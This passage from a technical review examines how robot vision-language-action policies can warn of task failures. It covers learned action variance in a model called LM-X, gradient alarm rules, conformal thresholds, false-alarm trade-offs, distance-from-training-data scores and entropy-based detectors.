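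| Jerk | size of aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁, for displacement commands a | fast, deliberate movement |
| Chunk disagreement | distance between the old and new chunks over the time that both cover | useful new information in the image |

Reversals should be computed from both the commands and the measured joint positions. If the joints swing back and forth while the commands stay steady, the controller is the likely cause. Chunk disagreement can be measured only where chunks overlap, so it is unavailable for a policy that executes every chunk to the end.

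Jerk is a poor proxy for failure. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, their smoothing method reduced jerk at chunk boundaries from 0.195 to 0.141, while success barely changed (94.8% before, 95.7% after). Averaging overlapping chunks, which can make the robot aim between two grips, reduced jerk to 0.031, but success fell to 82.7%. *ChunkFlow* (2026) also describes a smoothing method that removed much of the fast back-and-forth motion but lowered success to 83.7%.

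Researchers could record a few hundred rollouts across several tasks and log U_t for each arm. Two people who can't see the variance would mark when each arm hesitates or oscillates, and the researchers would check these labels against the four measures. They should compare marked moments with unmarked ones in the same phase of the same task, such as the last 3 cm before a grasp. Otherwise, variance that rises at every grasp would look like a response to hesitation. They should also report the share of hesitations without a peak and the share of peaks without a hesitation, with error bars that treat each rollout as one observation because neighbouring moments are not independent.

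Two interventions would then help to separate the causes. One would make the policy keep its first choice of grip, as in Yang's experiment. If redrawing causes the oscillation, the arm should stop wavering even though the variance at the decision remains high. The other would delay the images slightly or reduce the damping, which should make the arm shake. If the variance reflects only doubt about the action, it should stay about the same for the same images, though it might rise later in the rollout, once the shaking has moved the arm into positions that the demonstrators never visited.

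## How far ahead does rising variance warn of a failure?

In tests on seven real tasks, LM-X's alarm went off an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure began, at a threshold that also produced a false alarm in about one in ten successful rollouts. Lou and colleagues do not report how often the robot failed without an alarm.

### From a variance to an alarm

The simplest alarm rule compares the uncertainty level U_t with a threshold. Lou and colleagues instead use the uncertainty gradient

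G_t = U_t − U_{t−1}

and raise an alarm when it exceeds its threshold three times in a row. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 for the level and 0.4 for the gradient, and the variance behaves as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U_t | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| G_t | | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Both rules raise an alarm at step 5. The level alarm stays on, but the gradient alarm clears at step 6 even though the variance is still as high. If the variance had instead risen by 0.1 per step, only the level rule would eventually have raised an alarm.

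The gradient rule does not flag variance that is high but steady, such as the harmless variance that comes from demonstrators crossing an empty table in different ways. For the same reason, it will miss a robot whose uncertainty stays high.

Requiring three crossings in a row filters out noise, because a single noisy peak makes U_t jump up and then fall back, which produces only one crossing. In the example, an alarm means the variance has risen by more than 1.2 over three steps.

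Alarms in other fields use similar rules. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes a counter that goes up by one with each positive reading, returns to zero with each negative one, and raises an alert when it reaches a set number. Raising that number reduces false alarms but delays the alert.

A run requirement also lets the operator lower the threshold without causing more false alarms, but this did not make the first alarm earlier in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026). The paper tested alarms for language model failures, requiring 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens (pieces of words) in a row. Longer runs lowered the threshold, but the alarm had to wait for the run to finish. For LM-X the wait is short, about 0.07 seconds from the first crossing to the third if the monitor computes a new variance 30 times per second.

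Another option is to add up the scores from the last few predictions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that alarms based on a single moment went off in most of the successful rollouts, and that a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms with only a slight delay. When they added up all scores since the start of the rollout, the alarms came much later. They concluded that such a sum works as a failure signal mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

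### A threshold from successful rollouts

Failures are rare and can be expensive to collect, so researchers usually set the threshold using successful rollouts alone. The conformal method does this with a guarantee on false alarms. Take M successful rollouts and write down the highest score in each. (For a rule with three crossings, the score at each step is the smallest of the last three gradients.) To get a false-alarm rate of at most δ, use the k-th smallest of these peaks as the threshold, where

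k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 50 rollouts and δ = 0.1, k is 46, which leaves four peaks above the threshold. The peak of a new successful rollout can fall below all the old peaks, between two of them, or above them all, which gives 51 possible places. If the new rollout is like the old ones, each place is equally likely. Five of the places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%.

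The argument works for any score, even a variance that is far too small. But the guarantee covers only successes, so a score unrelated to failure also satisfies it.

The 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the team might have recorded, so the actual rate with any one set can be higher or lower. According to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the share of new successes that raise no alarm follows a Beta(k, M − k + 1) distribution. With 50 rollouts and a 10% target, the false-alarm rate would be between about 4% and 17% for nine sets out of ten. With 1,000 rollouts, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes as enough for most purposes, it would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of 10%.

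Robot data often falls far short of that. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) had five calibration runs for each sequence of real-robot rollouts. With five runs, even if the threshold is set at their highest peak, a new successful run has a one-in-six chance of triggering a false alarm. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 10% requires at least nine runs.

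Lou and colleagues chose the threshold at which 10% of successful validation rollouts raised an alarm, without the conformal correction. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also uses an uncorrected threshold and treats the resulting false-alarm rate as approximate. With 50 validation rollouts, omitting the correction would raise the expected false-alarm rate to at most 11.8%. This effect is small compared with the chance variation from which rollouts end up in the validation set.

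### When the new rollouts are different

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that new rollouts resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that if the old and new rollouts were shuffled together, you couldn't tell from their scores which were new. Different lighting or a replacement gripper can make this assumption false.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested their monitor on rollouts that included altered objects and positions. They set target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, averaging 5.5%, but the two thresholds that come with a guarantee produced average rates of 13% and 16%. They attribute the excess to the unfamiliar scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, where the guarantee does not strictly hold either. It relies on the observation that scores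 in successful rollouts look similar for both.

A robot can also adjust the threshold as it works. Jadhav and colleagues change it only after successes, because an alarm during a failure is never false. With their settings, on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a success with an alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one. These changes balance when one success in ten has an alarm, which is the target rate. Whatever the scores, the overall false-alarm rate after N successes is within 21/N of the target, which is about two percentage points after a thousand successes. In simulation, this method kept false alarms near the target, except when two kinds of change occurred together. Adjusting the threshold can't help if failed rollouts no longer score higher than successful ones, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

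The threshold may also vary during a rollout. If the variance normally peaks at the grasp, a constant threshold has to lie above that peak, so a smaller but unusual rise earlier in the task won't cross it. Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared a constant threshold with two that vary over time, using the same scores. One follows the average score of successful rollouts, plus a margin wide enough to keep the guarantee for the whole rollout. The other is set separately for each step and has no such guarantee.

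| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% of maximum length |
| Average plus a margin | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The step-by-step threshold gave earlier warnings and caught more failures, but flagged more than a third of the successes. Any claim about how early a monitor warns therefore needs to include a false-alarm rate, as Lou and colleagues do. Thresholds that vary with time can also raise a false alarm when a robot does everything right but a few seconds late.

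### Does a high variance pick out the bad commands?

Lou and colleagues tested the variance in two ways on seven tasks with real robots. They first checked whether chunks with high variance had large errors, using 50 held-out episodes per task. For each chunk, they averaged the variance over the part that the robot would execute and compared the predicted commands with the correct ones. They counted a chunk as bad if its error exceeded the cutoff for the worst tenth in a separate validation set.

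Their measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). If we sort 1,000 chunks, 100 of them bad, by variance and flag them from highest to lowest, precision is the share of flagged chunks that are bad, and recall is the share of bad chunks flagged so far. The AUPRC is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.10, the share of bad chunks.

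LM-X scored an average of 0.59, ranging from 0.47 for folding cloth to 0.68 for inserting a small part. This means that about six in ten flagged chunks were bad at a typical point on the curve. A version trained only on the data for each task, without the large-scale pretraining, averaged 0.49.

This is good evidence that the variance tracks the size of the error, which is what the loss trains it to do. But the error here is the distance from one recorded demonstration. If the demonstrator gripped the bread from the side and the policy gripped it from above, the chunk would count as bad even though the grip would have worked.

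A monitor can also rank steps well and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a monitor on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within failed rollouts, its AUROC was 0.972, but its AUPRC was only 0.352, because such steps are rare and even a small share of the ordinary steps can outnumber them. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on normal images, the monitor started a warning 3.32 times per episode on those same images, because the threshold flags one step in twenty and an episode has hundreds of steps. Lou and colleagues avoid this problem in their second test by counting false alarms per rollout instead of per step.

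### A second and a half

For the second test, the team recorded ten failures per task, marked when each began, and measured the time from the first gradient alarm to the start of the failure.

| Task | Lead time with pretraining (s) | Lead time without (s) | AUPRC with pretraining | AUPRC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a tape roll | 1.85 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Sorting tableware | 1.66 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
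| Placing a bottle, one arm | 1.54 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Inserting batteries | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Placing a bottle, two arms | 1.45 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Folding cloth | 1.44 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Inserting a small part | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **1.54** | **0.93** | **0.59** | **0.49** |

LM-X's training data runs at 30 steps per second, so 1.54 seconds is about 46 steps, or one and a half chunks. This time is useful for an alarm only if the monitor computes the variance often. If the robot computed it only once per fully executed chunk, the third crossing would come two seconds after the first.

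Pretraining lengthened the warning lead time on every task, by 0.43 to 1.03 seconds. Part insertion, where the variance ranked errors best (the highest AUPRC), had the shortest lead time, while the tape roll had the longest lead time and a below-average AUPRC. The two measures can differ in this way because the AUPRC uses the level of the variance and the alarm uses its gradient.

The team reports average warning times without a spread or confidence intervals, and ten failures per task is a small sample. A mean of 1.5 seconds could come from ten warnings of 1.5 seconds, or from five of 0.2 seconds and five of 2.8. The team also does not describe how it obtained the failures. LM-X succeeded at sorting tableware in 90% of its trials, so collecting ten natural failures would take about a hundred attempts. If the team provoked some of the failures, these might be easier or harder to anticipate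 than natural ones.

The result also depends on where the team marked the start of each failure. In the earlier spill example, the two candidate moments were 2.7 seconds apart, which is longer than LM-X's average lead time.

### Failures without an alarm

An average lead time is hard to interpret without the share of failures that raised an alarm. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at a random moment in 10% of all rollouts, regardless of whether the robot fails. If failures begin 20 seconds into a rollout, the few alarms that come before a failure will be 10 seconds early on average. This monitor would be useless for predicting failures, but its average lead time would be more than six times LM-X's.

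It is also unclear whether LM-X's average lead time counts failures without an alarm as zero or leaves them out. If three in ten failures had no alarm and were counted as zero, the rest would have had a mean lead time of 2.2 seconds.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for missed failures, timestep-wise accuracy (TWA). A failure flagged at time t in a task with maximum length T scores 1 − t/T, so an alarm at 30% of the maximum length scores 0.7. A missed failure scores 0. TWA is the mean of the average score per failure and the share of successes without an alarm. Lou and colleagues report neither TWA nor the share of failures flagged.

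That share would not be enough by itself, because a monitor also has to do well on lead time. On one set of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues found that an alarm based only on elapsed time could flag every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%, because failed rollouts continued until the time limit while most successes ended earlier. Such an alarm usually comes long after the robot has gone wrong, so its lead time would be poor.

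*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks whether the camera images change as expected. Using the wrist camera, it flagged 95.6% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The researchers caused most of these failures themselves, for instance by forcing the gripper open, and no monitor could have predicted that. The timing gap therefore doesn't show that LM-X's warnings are two and a half seconds better.

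No other detector ran on LM-X's 70 failures, so it is unknown whether a simpler signal, such as sudden jerks in the commands, would have warned as early. The comparison with and without pretraining shows that pretraining makes the variance more useful, but it can't show whether a learned variance is better than the alternatives, because both versions have the variance output. The alarms also had no effect on the robot, so the test didn't measure whether a second and a half of warning is enough to save the task.

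### Warnings during a successful insertion

One recording shows what triggers the warning. The robot has to pick up a part, push its 3 by 5 millimetre tip into a slot, and then line up two small screws with their holes. As the gripper aims for the part, U_t rises quickly, G_t crosses its threshold and the warning comes on. The warning clears once the gripper holds the part, although U_t stays high for a while. A second warning comes on as the arm begins the insertion, when a tiny error in position can cause a large error in the commands. It clears after the tip is in the slot and the variance levels off.

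Encouragingly, both warnings come when a mistake is likely, but Lou and colleagues describe no failure in this recording. If the rollout succeeded, both were false alarms by the definition used to set the threshold, and the rollout is among the 10% in which false alarms are expected. An operator would take such a warning as a sign of a difficult step more than of an imminent failure.

Harmless warnings can also affect the measured lead times. If the first warning comes while the robot is aiming, and the robot then fails at the insertion for an unrelated reason, the time between the two still counts as lead time. Comparing failures with successes at the same stage of the task would show how much of the 1.54 seconds comes from such coincidences.

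### How many alarms would be real?

Whether a 10% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the robot fails. LM-X succeeded in 73.5% of its real-world trials. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include 265 failures and 735 successes, and about 74 of the successes would raise false alarms. If the robot improved to 99% success, 1,000 runs would include only 10 failures but 99 false alarms.

| In 1,000 runs | 73.5% success | 99% success |
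|---|---|---|
| Failures | 265 | 10 |
| False alarms | 74 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real, if every failure raises one | 78% | 9% |
| Share of alarms that are real, if half of the failures do | 64% | 5% |

With the better robot, an operator who checked every alarm would find nothing wrong at least nine times out of ten, and would probably stop checking. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1% for false alarms to be no more common than failures. The conformal method needs at least 99 successful rollouts to guarantee that rate. Lowering the rate also means raising the alarm threshold, so the alarm would miss more failures or go off later. Lou and colleagues report lead times only at the 10% rate, so it is unclear how much of the 1.54-second lead time would remain.

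How many false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, work this out for a robot that responds to every alarm by stopping and starting over. If a share p of runs fail and the monitor catches a share d of those failures, the highest false-alarm rate that still pays off is

p/(1 − p) × d × (cost saved by stopping a failure early) / (cost of a false alarm)

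Raising the success rate from 73.5% to 99% lowers the ratio of failures to successes, p/(1 − p), from 0.36 to 0.010. If the other terms stay the same, the acceptable number of false alarms per success falls to about one thirty-sixth of its previous value.

For two strong policies in simulation, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated a limit of 2.0% to 3.3% on the false-alarm rate, even for an ideal detector that recognises every failure at the first step. LM-X's 10% would be far too high by that standard, but every failure in their simulations ran until the time limit, so stopping early saved only time. If a failure can break the part or injure someone, stopping it matters much more, and a 10% false-alarm rate could be acceptable.

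## Can a robot fail while its predicted variance stays low?

A robot can fail while its predicted variance stays low. LM-X learns to predict variance from its errors on training data, so in an unfamiliar scene it has to extrapolate, and its prediction may be far too low. A robot can also fail in a familiar scene, for example when it sends a normal command and the bread slips. Variance can also be high in a rollout that succeeds, because several different movements would have worked. Some researchers therefore measure unfamiliarity separately.

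### A wide loaf and a breadstick

Suppose the training data contain loaves between 5 and 15 cm wide, and the network's squared error is 1 cm² for the narrowest and 4 cm² for the widest. LM-X outputs the logarithm of the variance, so suppose this logarithm rises in a straight line between the two. For a loaf x cm wide, the variance is then

σ² = 4^((x − 5)/10)

This gives a variance of 64 cm² for a loaf 35 cm wide and 0.6 cm² for a breadstick 1 cm wide, neither of which the robot has ever gripped. The loaf would probably set off an alarm. The breadstick gets the lowest variance of all, even though it may be harder to grip than anything in the training data.

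Real networks don't extrapolate in straight lines, but two networks with the same loss can still predict very different variances for the breadstick.

Variance may also stay low when a network responds to a new scene as it would to a familiar one. When Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped two objects, most of the VLAs they tested closed the gripper at the target's old location. If every demonstrator had reached for that location, the predicted variance for that movement could easily be low. It is unknown whether LM-X's variance would stay low in such a case, because Lou and colleagues list moved objects, blocked views, unexpected contact and changed instructions as tests still to be done.

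### What LM-X learns from failed rollouts

Lou and colleagues never trained the variance output on LM-X's failed rollouts, although these contain missed grasps, stalls and switches from one target to another. They used the failures only to train the progress output, once every 100 pretraining steps, or about 7,000 times in 700,000 steps. The later training for individual tasks used only successful episodes.

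Leaving failed rollouts out of training makes sense because they record the failing policy's mistakes, such as closing the gripper beside the bread instead of on it, and LM-X would learn to copy them. Training only the variance output on failures would also be difficult, because the recording contains no correct command to measure the error against.

As a result, the variance output has learned about missed grasps only to the extent that successful demonstrations include recoveries from them. After a miss, LM-X's progress estimate can draw on relevant training data, while its variance may be an extrapolation. (Lou and colleagues do not specify whether the vision-language network that both outputs share changed during the failure steps. If it did, the failures may have altered the features that the variance output reads, but they still gave it no examples of what to predict.)

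This is compatible with the average warning of 1.54 seconds. Many failures probably begin in places the demonstrators visited, such as just above a slot, where the network has learned that its errors are large. Failures that begin elsewhere are more likely to occur without an alarm. Lou and colleagues advise against relying on the variance alone in safety-critical systems and recommend adding collision checks, contact monitoring and an independent anomaly detector.

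### "Put away cans"

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises when a robot's instructions become vaguer. They used ten tabletop tasks from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark with instructions at three levels of detail. For one task, the specific instruction was "Put the small canned tuna in the grey bin", the default "Put the canned food in the grey bin", and the vague one "Put away cans". The policy was a version of π₀.₅ trained on DROID, a collection of real-robot demonstrations, and had not been trained on RoboLab. The team measured success over 100 rollouts per task and wording. They computed uncertainty from the first observation of 80 of these rollouts, keeping the images and joint positions fixed across wordings.

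One study compared seven uncertainty estimators, including BayesDiff and its own method, CoMP. All seven measure how much the output would change if the network's last layer had slightly different weights. With the ordinary last layer, the estimates barely changed as the instructions became vaguer.

The formula for a single velocity suggests why. Its variance is

φᵀΣφ

where φ is the list of 1,024 numbers that the last layer receives and Σ describes the uncertainty in that layer's weights. If two instructions produce nearly the same φ, they get nearly the same variance. Training can easily cause this, because φ only has to contain what determines the velocity. Any sign that the instruction was vague may be gone by then.

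The team therefore appended averages of features that π₀.₅ had computed earlier, one for the images from each of two cameras and one for the language. This lengthened the list to 7,168 numbers. The weights on the new numbers are zero, so the robot's actions don't change, but the uncertainty in those weights now counts towards the variance. With this change, six of the seven estimators rose as the wording became vaguer. The seventh, DECU, was already at its maximum.

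Unlike these estimators, LM-X does not measure uncertainty about its weights. But its variance output is also a final layer, and it uses the same features as the action output, so two scenes with the same final features must get the same variance. LM-X's training does at least encourage features that help predict the size of errors.

It is less clear that the estimators detected ambiguity, because the rise in estimated uncertainty may have come from new wording as much as from vague wording. The team had fitted Σ on successful RoboLab rollouts with the specific wording, mixed with data from DROID, so the other wordings were also less familiar. In one task, the vague instruction only drops the last word from "Stack the left bowl on the right bowl", which leaves little doubt about what to do.

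Greater sensitivity also did not reliably improve failure detection. On nine tasks from the LIBERO-90 suite, the longer list raised detection accuracy for three of the seven estimators and lowered it for four. Accuracy fell most for velocity-field disagreement (VFD), from 0.757 to 0.613, where 0.5 is chance. On the robomimic tasks, accuracy improved for five of the seven.

### Measuring distance from the training data

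Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure unfamiliarity directly. Their method leaves the trained policy unchanged and compares its embedding of the current observation (a list of numbers the network computes from it) with its embeddings of the training observations. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain with distance from its data:

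u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here z is the current embedding and Z the set of training embeddings. The similarity k falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, K contains the similarities among the training embeddings, and λ is a small constant. With a single training observation at distance d, the score is

u = 1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)/(1 + λ)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. For λ = 0.01, u is 0.01 at the training observation itself, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The breadstick would therefore get a high score, provided that its embedding lies far from those of the loaves.

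The formula for u contains no actions, so u stays low even if half the demonstrators gripped the bread from the side and half from above. A variance learned from their commands may rise in that case.

The team built two such scores for SmolVLA. KV-CTX uses the vision-language network's features plus eight numbers describing the robot's state, and KV-DEC uses features from the part that generates actions. On LIBERO-10, the policy tended to fail more often at tasks with higher average uncertainty, with rank correlations of 0.77 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for KV-DEC. Disagreement between two separately trained policies also had a correlation of 0.75, but computing it for 500 starting scenes took 38.8 minutes, compared with 0.8 minutes for KV-CTX and 8.9 for KV-DEC.

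These correlations look less impressive given that a score that counted only the training demonstrations for each task reached 0.82. Within a task, where that count is constant, the scores were much weaker. After ten rounds of additional training, KV-DEC ranked failing starts above successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, and KV-CTX reached 0.57.

The team then trained new policies on all ten tasks and changed the starting scenes. They also fitted a separate score to each camera, the instruction and the robot's state, using features taken before the network mixes these inputs. The table shows how well the scores distinguished changed scenes from unchanged ones, measured by AUROC.

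| Change | Best single-input score | KV-CTX | KV-DEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in the instruction | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Wrist camera image black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target moved by 10 cm | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Mild noise on both images | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Instruction from another task, its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

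A 3 cm error in the reported position could easily make a gripper miss, yet KV-CTX did no better than chance at detecting it, probably because only eight of its 2,888 input numbers describe the robot's state. The separate score for the state detected it every time. In the last row, the instruction and the scene are each familiar but don't belong together, so only scores that combine the inputs detect the mismatch.

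Unfamiliar scenes are not always harmful. The policy failed every time with a black wrist image, but the mild noise caused no observed loss of success. Some changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while some scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered it by about 40. Across all changes, detection and harm were still closely correlated (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, depending on the score). KV-DEC's AUROC for predicting failure within a task was 0.79 on a set of starts that included changed scenes, compared with 0.61 on standard starts. Unfamiliarity seems to be a useful warning mainly when unfamiliar conditions cause the failures.

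Keller and colleagues also changed scenes partway through rollouts, and both scores usually rose afterwards. They did not test whether the rise came before a failure or how many false alarms it would cause over a whole rollout. All their experiments used one small VLA in simulation.

### Failing on familiar ground

A robot can fail at a task even after extensive training on it. Lou and colleagues trained LM-X on at least 500 episodes of battery insertion, but it inserted the batteries correctly in only 40% of its trials. The scenes were presumably familiar, so a score like u would be low. A learned variance is more likely to be high, because the network can learn where its errors on such scenes are large.

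Neither measure can predict failures caused by chance. Keller and colleagues ran their policies three times from each starting scene, and after ten rounds of training, 44% of the variance in outcomes was between runs from the same start. No score computed from the first image could have predicted that part. A monitor that keeps computing scores during the rollout can predict some of it, but not if the scene looks normal until the bread slips.

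### Variance as freedom

Robot researchers used variance to describe tasks long before they used it to monitor VLAs. Arduengo, Colomé and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration*, modelled a demonstrated movement as a Gaussian process over time. In their example, the start and end positions are tightly constrained, but the path between them can vary. A standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise everywhere, so it can't represent this difference. They fitted a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the noise, which made the variance small at the ends and large in the middle.

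Arduengo and colleagues used this variance to adjust how the arm responds to forces, rather than to raise alarms. A monitor with a constant threshold on the variance would raise its alarm halfway along the path, where the robot has the most freedom. An arm crossing an empty table has the same kind of freedom. In LM-X's recordings, however, high variance during successful rollouts occurred at more delicate moments, such as the start of an insertion, so it reflected difficulty more than freedom.

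In the 2020 model, Arduengo and colleagues combine the demonstrators' variation at a given moment and the uncertainty due to missing data into one total variance, the "task uncertainty". A total of 4.4 cm² could therefore be 4 cm² of harmless variation and 0.4 cm² of uncertainty due to missing data, or the other way round.

### One score or two

Adding the variance and unfamiliarity scores can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose crossing the empty table scores 4 for variance and 0 for unfamiliarity, while the unfamiliar basket with the tall handle scores 1 and 2. The sums are 4 and 3, so any threshold on the sum that flags the basket also flags the table. A separate threshold on unfamiliarity would flag only the basket.

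Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested two separate uncertainty signals on a simulated arm that lifts a cube. The policy uses 36 numbers, such as joint positions and the cube's location, and no camera images. The first signal, which they call aleatoric, measures how far these numbers are from their normal range, allowing for correlations between them. When it is high, the system replaces the sensor reading with an average of five readings. The second, which they call epistemic, comes from five networks that predict how the numbers will change after each command. If their average prediction is too far off, the system weakens the robot's commands by 30%. The networks were trained on noisy inputs with clean targets so that sensor noise alone would rarely trigger this response.

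The table gives success rates over 1,000 episodes per condition.

| Method | No disturbance | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always average readings | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always weaken commands | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Both responses if either signal is high | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
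| Only the matching response | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

The headline comparison under sensor noise is between the full method (94.2%) and the unmodified policy (63.8%). The 80.6% result is a better baseline for judging the value of separation, and the gain over it is 13.6 points. With both disturbances, the gain is 21 points.

These gains depend partly on how the responses work. The averaging uses the simulator's true state, which a real robot doesn't have. It also lowered success when the sensors were accurate, so the version with both responses did worse partly because of a flaw in the averaging and partly because it didn't separate the signals. Under sensor noise, averaging at every step did worse than averaging at about 85% of steps, which is odd because an average of five readings should be less noisy than one.

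Kumar and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.048 between the two signals over 21,324 pedestrian detections in a second experiment, on visual tracking in video. A low correlation alone would not show that either signal is useful. The cube task gives better evidence. Noisy sensors triggered the first signal on 85.2% of steps and the second on 1.8%. With the heavy cube and accurate sensors, the second signal was triggered on 12.4% of steps and the first on 6.1%, close to its normal rate of 4.8%.

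The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less reliable than the measurements they describe. Kumar and colleagues call distance from normal observations aleatoric, whereas Keller and colleagues use a closely related distance, computed on embeddings, to measure epistemic uncertainty. Either distance can be large because a sensor is noisy or because the object is new, and the distance alone doesn't distinguish the two. Averaging five readings would reduce the noise, but an unfamiliar basket would still be far from normal observations.

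Separate signals are most useful if the robot can respond to them differently. If it can only stop and call a person, it needs just one alarm, which could still go off when either signal crosses its own threshold. But if each signal falsely flags 10% of successful rollouts, together they flag up to 20%. Limiting each to 5% would keep the total within 10%, but the conformal method would then need at least 19 successful rollouts instead of nine, and the stricter thresholds would miss more failures.

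A second signal still seems worth trying for LM-X, because the learned variance can miss the breadstick case and a distance score can miss the batteries case. A score like KV-CTX doesn't require retraining the policy, so it could first be tested on the 70 recorded failures with little effort, if the camera images were saved.

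## Do other measures of a policy's uncertainty predict failure better?

Several other measures of uncertainty predict robot failures well above chance, but their developers did not test them against a learned variance like LM-X's, so nobody knows which works better. Researchers have tried sampling many action chunks, comparing networks with different weights, measuring how much the path from noise to action bends, and carrying uncertainty about the weights through the Euler steps. None of these methods needs a variance output, and the time they take ranges from almost none to nearly two seconds per decision.

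### Counting where the sampled chunks go

A flow-matching policy doesn't output probabilities, but running it many times on the same observation, with fresh noise each time, shows how widely its actions spread. The variance of these actions also rises when there are two good ways to grip an object, so Römer, Kobras and colleagues use entropy to measure the spread in FIPER, their failure-prediction system.

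The policy generates between 30 and 256 chunks, depending on the task. The computer works out where each chunk would put the gripper at each future step and divides the space into boxes of a fixed size. If a share p_c of the chunks falls into box c at some step, the entropy at that step is

−Σ p_c log₂ p_c

The sum of these entropies over the steps of the chunk is the action-chunk entropy (ACE).

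If 32 chunks split evenly between two grips 10 cm apart, their variance is 25 cm² and their entropy is 1 bit. If they were instead scattered evenly over eight neighbouring boxes, each 1 cm wide, the variance would be about 5 cm² and the entropy would be 3 bits. The two clean grips therefore look more worrying than the scatter when measured by variance, but less worrying when measured by entropy. Two grips still score one bit more than a single grip, so entropy reduces the effect of harmless variety without removing it.

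Treating each step separately keeps the number of boxes manageable. With eight boxes per step, an eight-step chunk could pass through them in almost 17 million ways, and 256 samples are far too few to estimate the probability of each.

FIPER combines this entropy with a detector of unfamiliar observations, based on random network distillation (RND). A network with fixed random weights turns the policy's embedding of each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, trained only on successful rollouts, learns to reproduce these numbers. Its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations because it wasn't trained on them.

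FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, summed over a recent window, exceed their thresholds. This reduces false alarms, because it can't go off more often than an alarm based on either score alone. But it also means that FIPER would miss the last section's failure with the unfamiliar breadstick if the sampled chunks all agree, and the failure with the batteries because the scene is familiar.

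The table shows averages over three simulated and two real tasks, in which many rollouts had altered objects or starting positions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Alarm when | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy is high | 92% | 44% | 74% | 0.63 |
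| RND error is high | 89% | 55% | 67% | 0.59 |
| Both are high (FIPER) | 91% | 35% | 78% | 0.65 |
| Either is high | 93% | 57% | 68% | 0.59 |

Requiring both signals removed about a fifth of the entropy score's false alarms and missed almost none of the failures it had caught. But nearly all of this gain came from the two real tasks, which had only 20 test rollouts each. Balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 96% for pushing a chair under a table and from 82% to 85% for folding a rope into a pretzel. On the simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 rollouts each, it changed by at most one percentage point. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same rollouts, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

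### A second network at the same point

Sampling varies the noise but always uses the same network, so it can't directly show what the network failed to learn. Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires comparing networks. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues create two by fine-tuning the same pretrained policy twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time, and then measure the velocity-field disagreement (VFD) between them.

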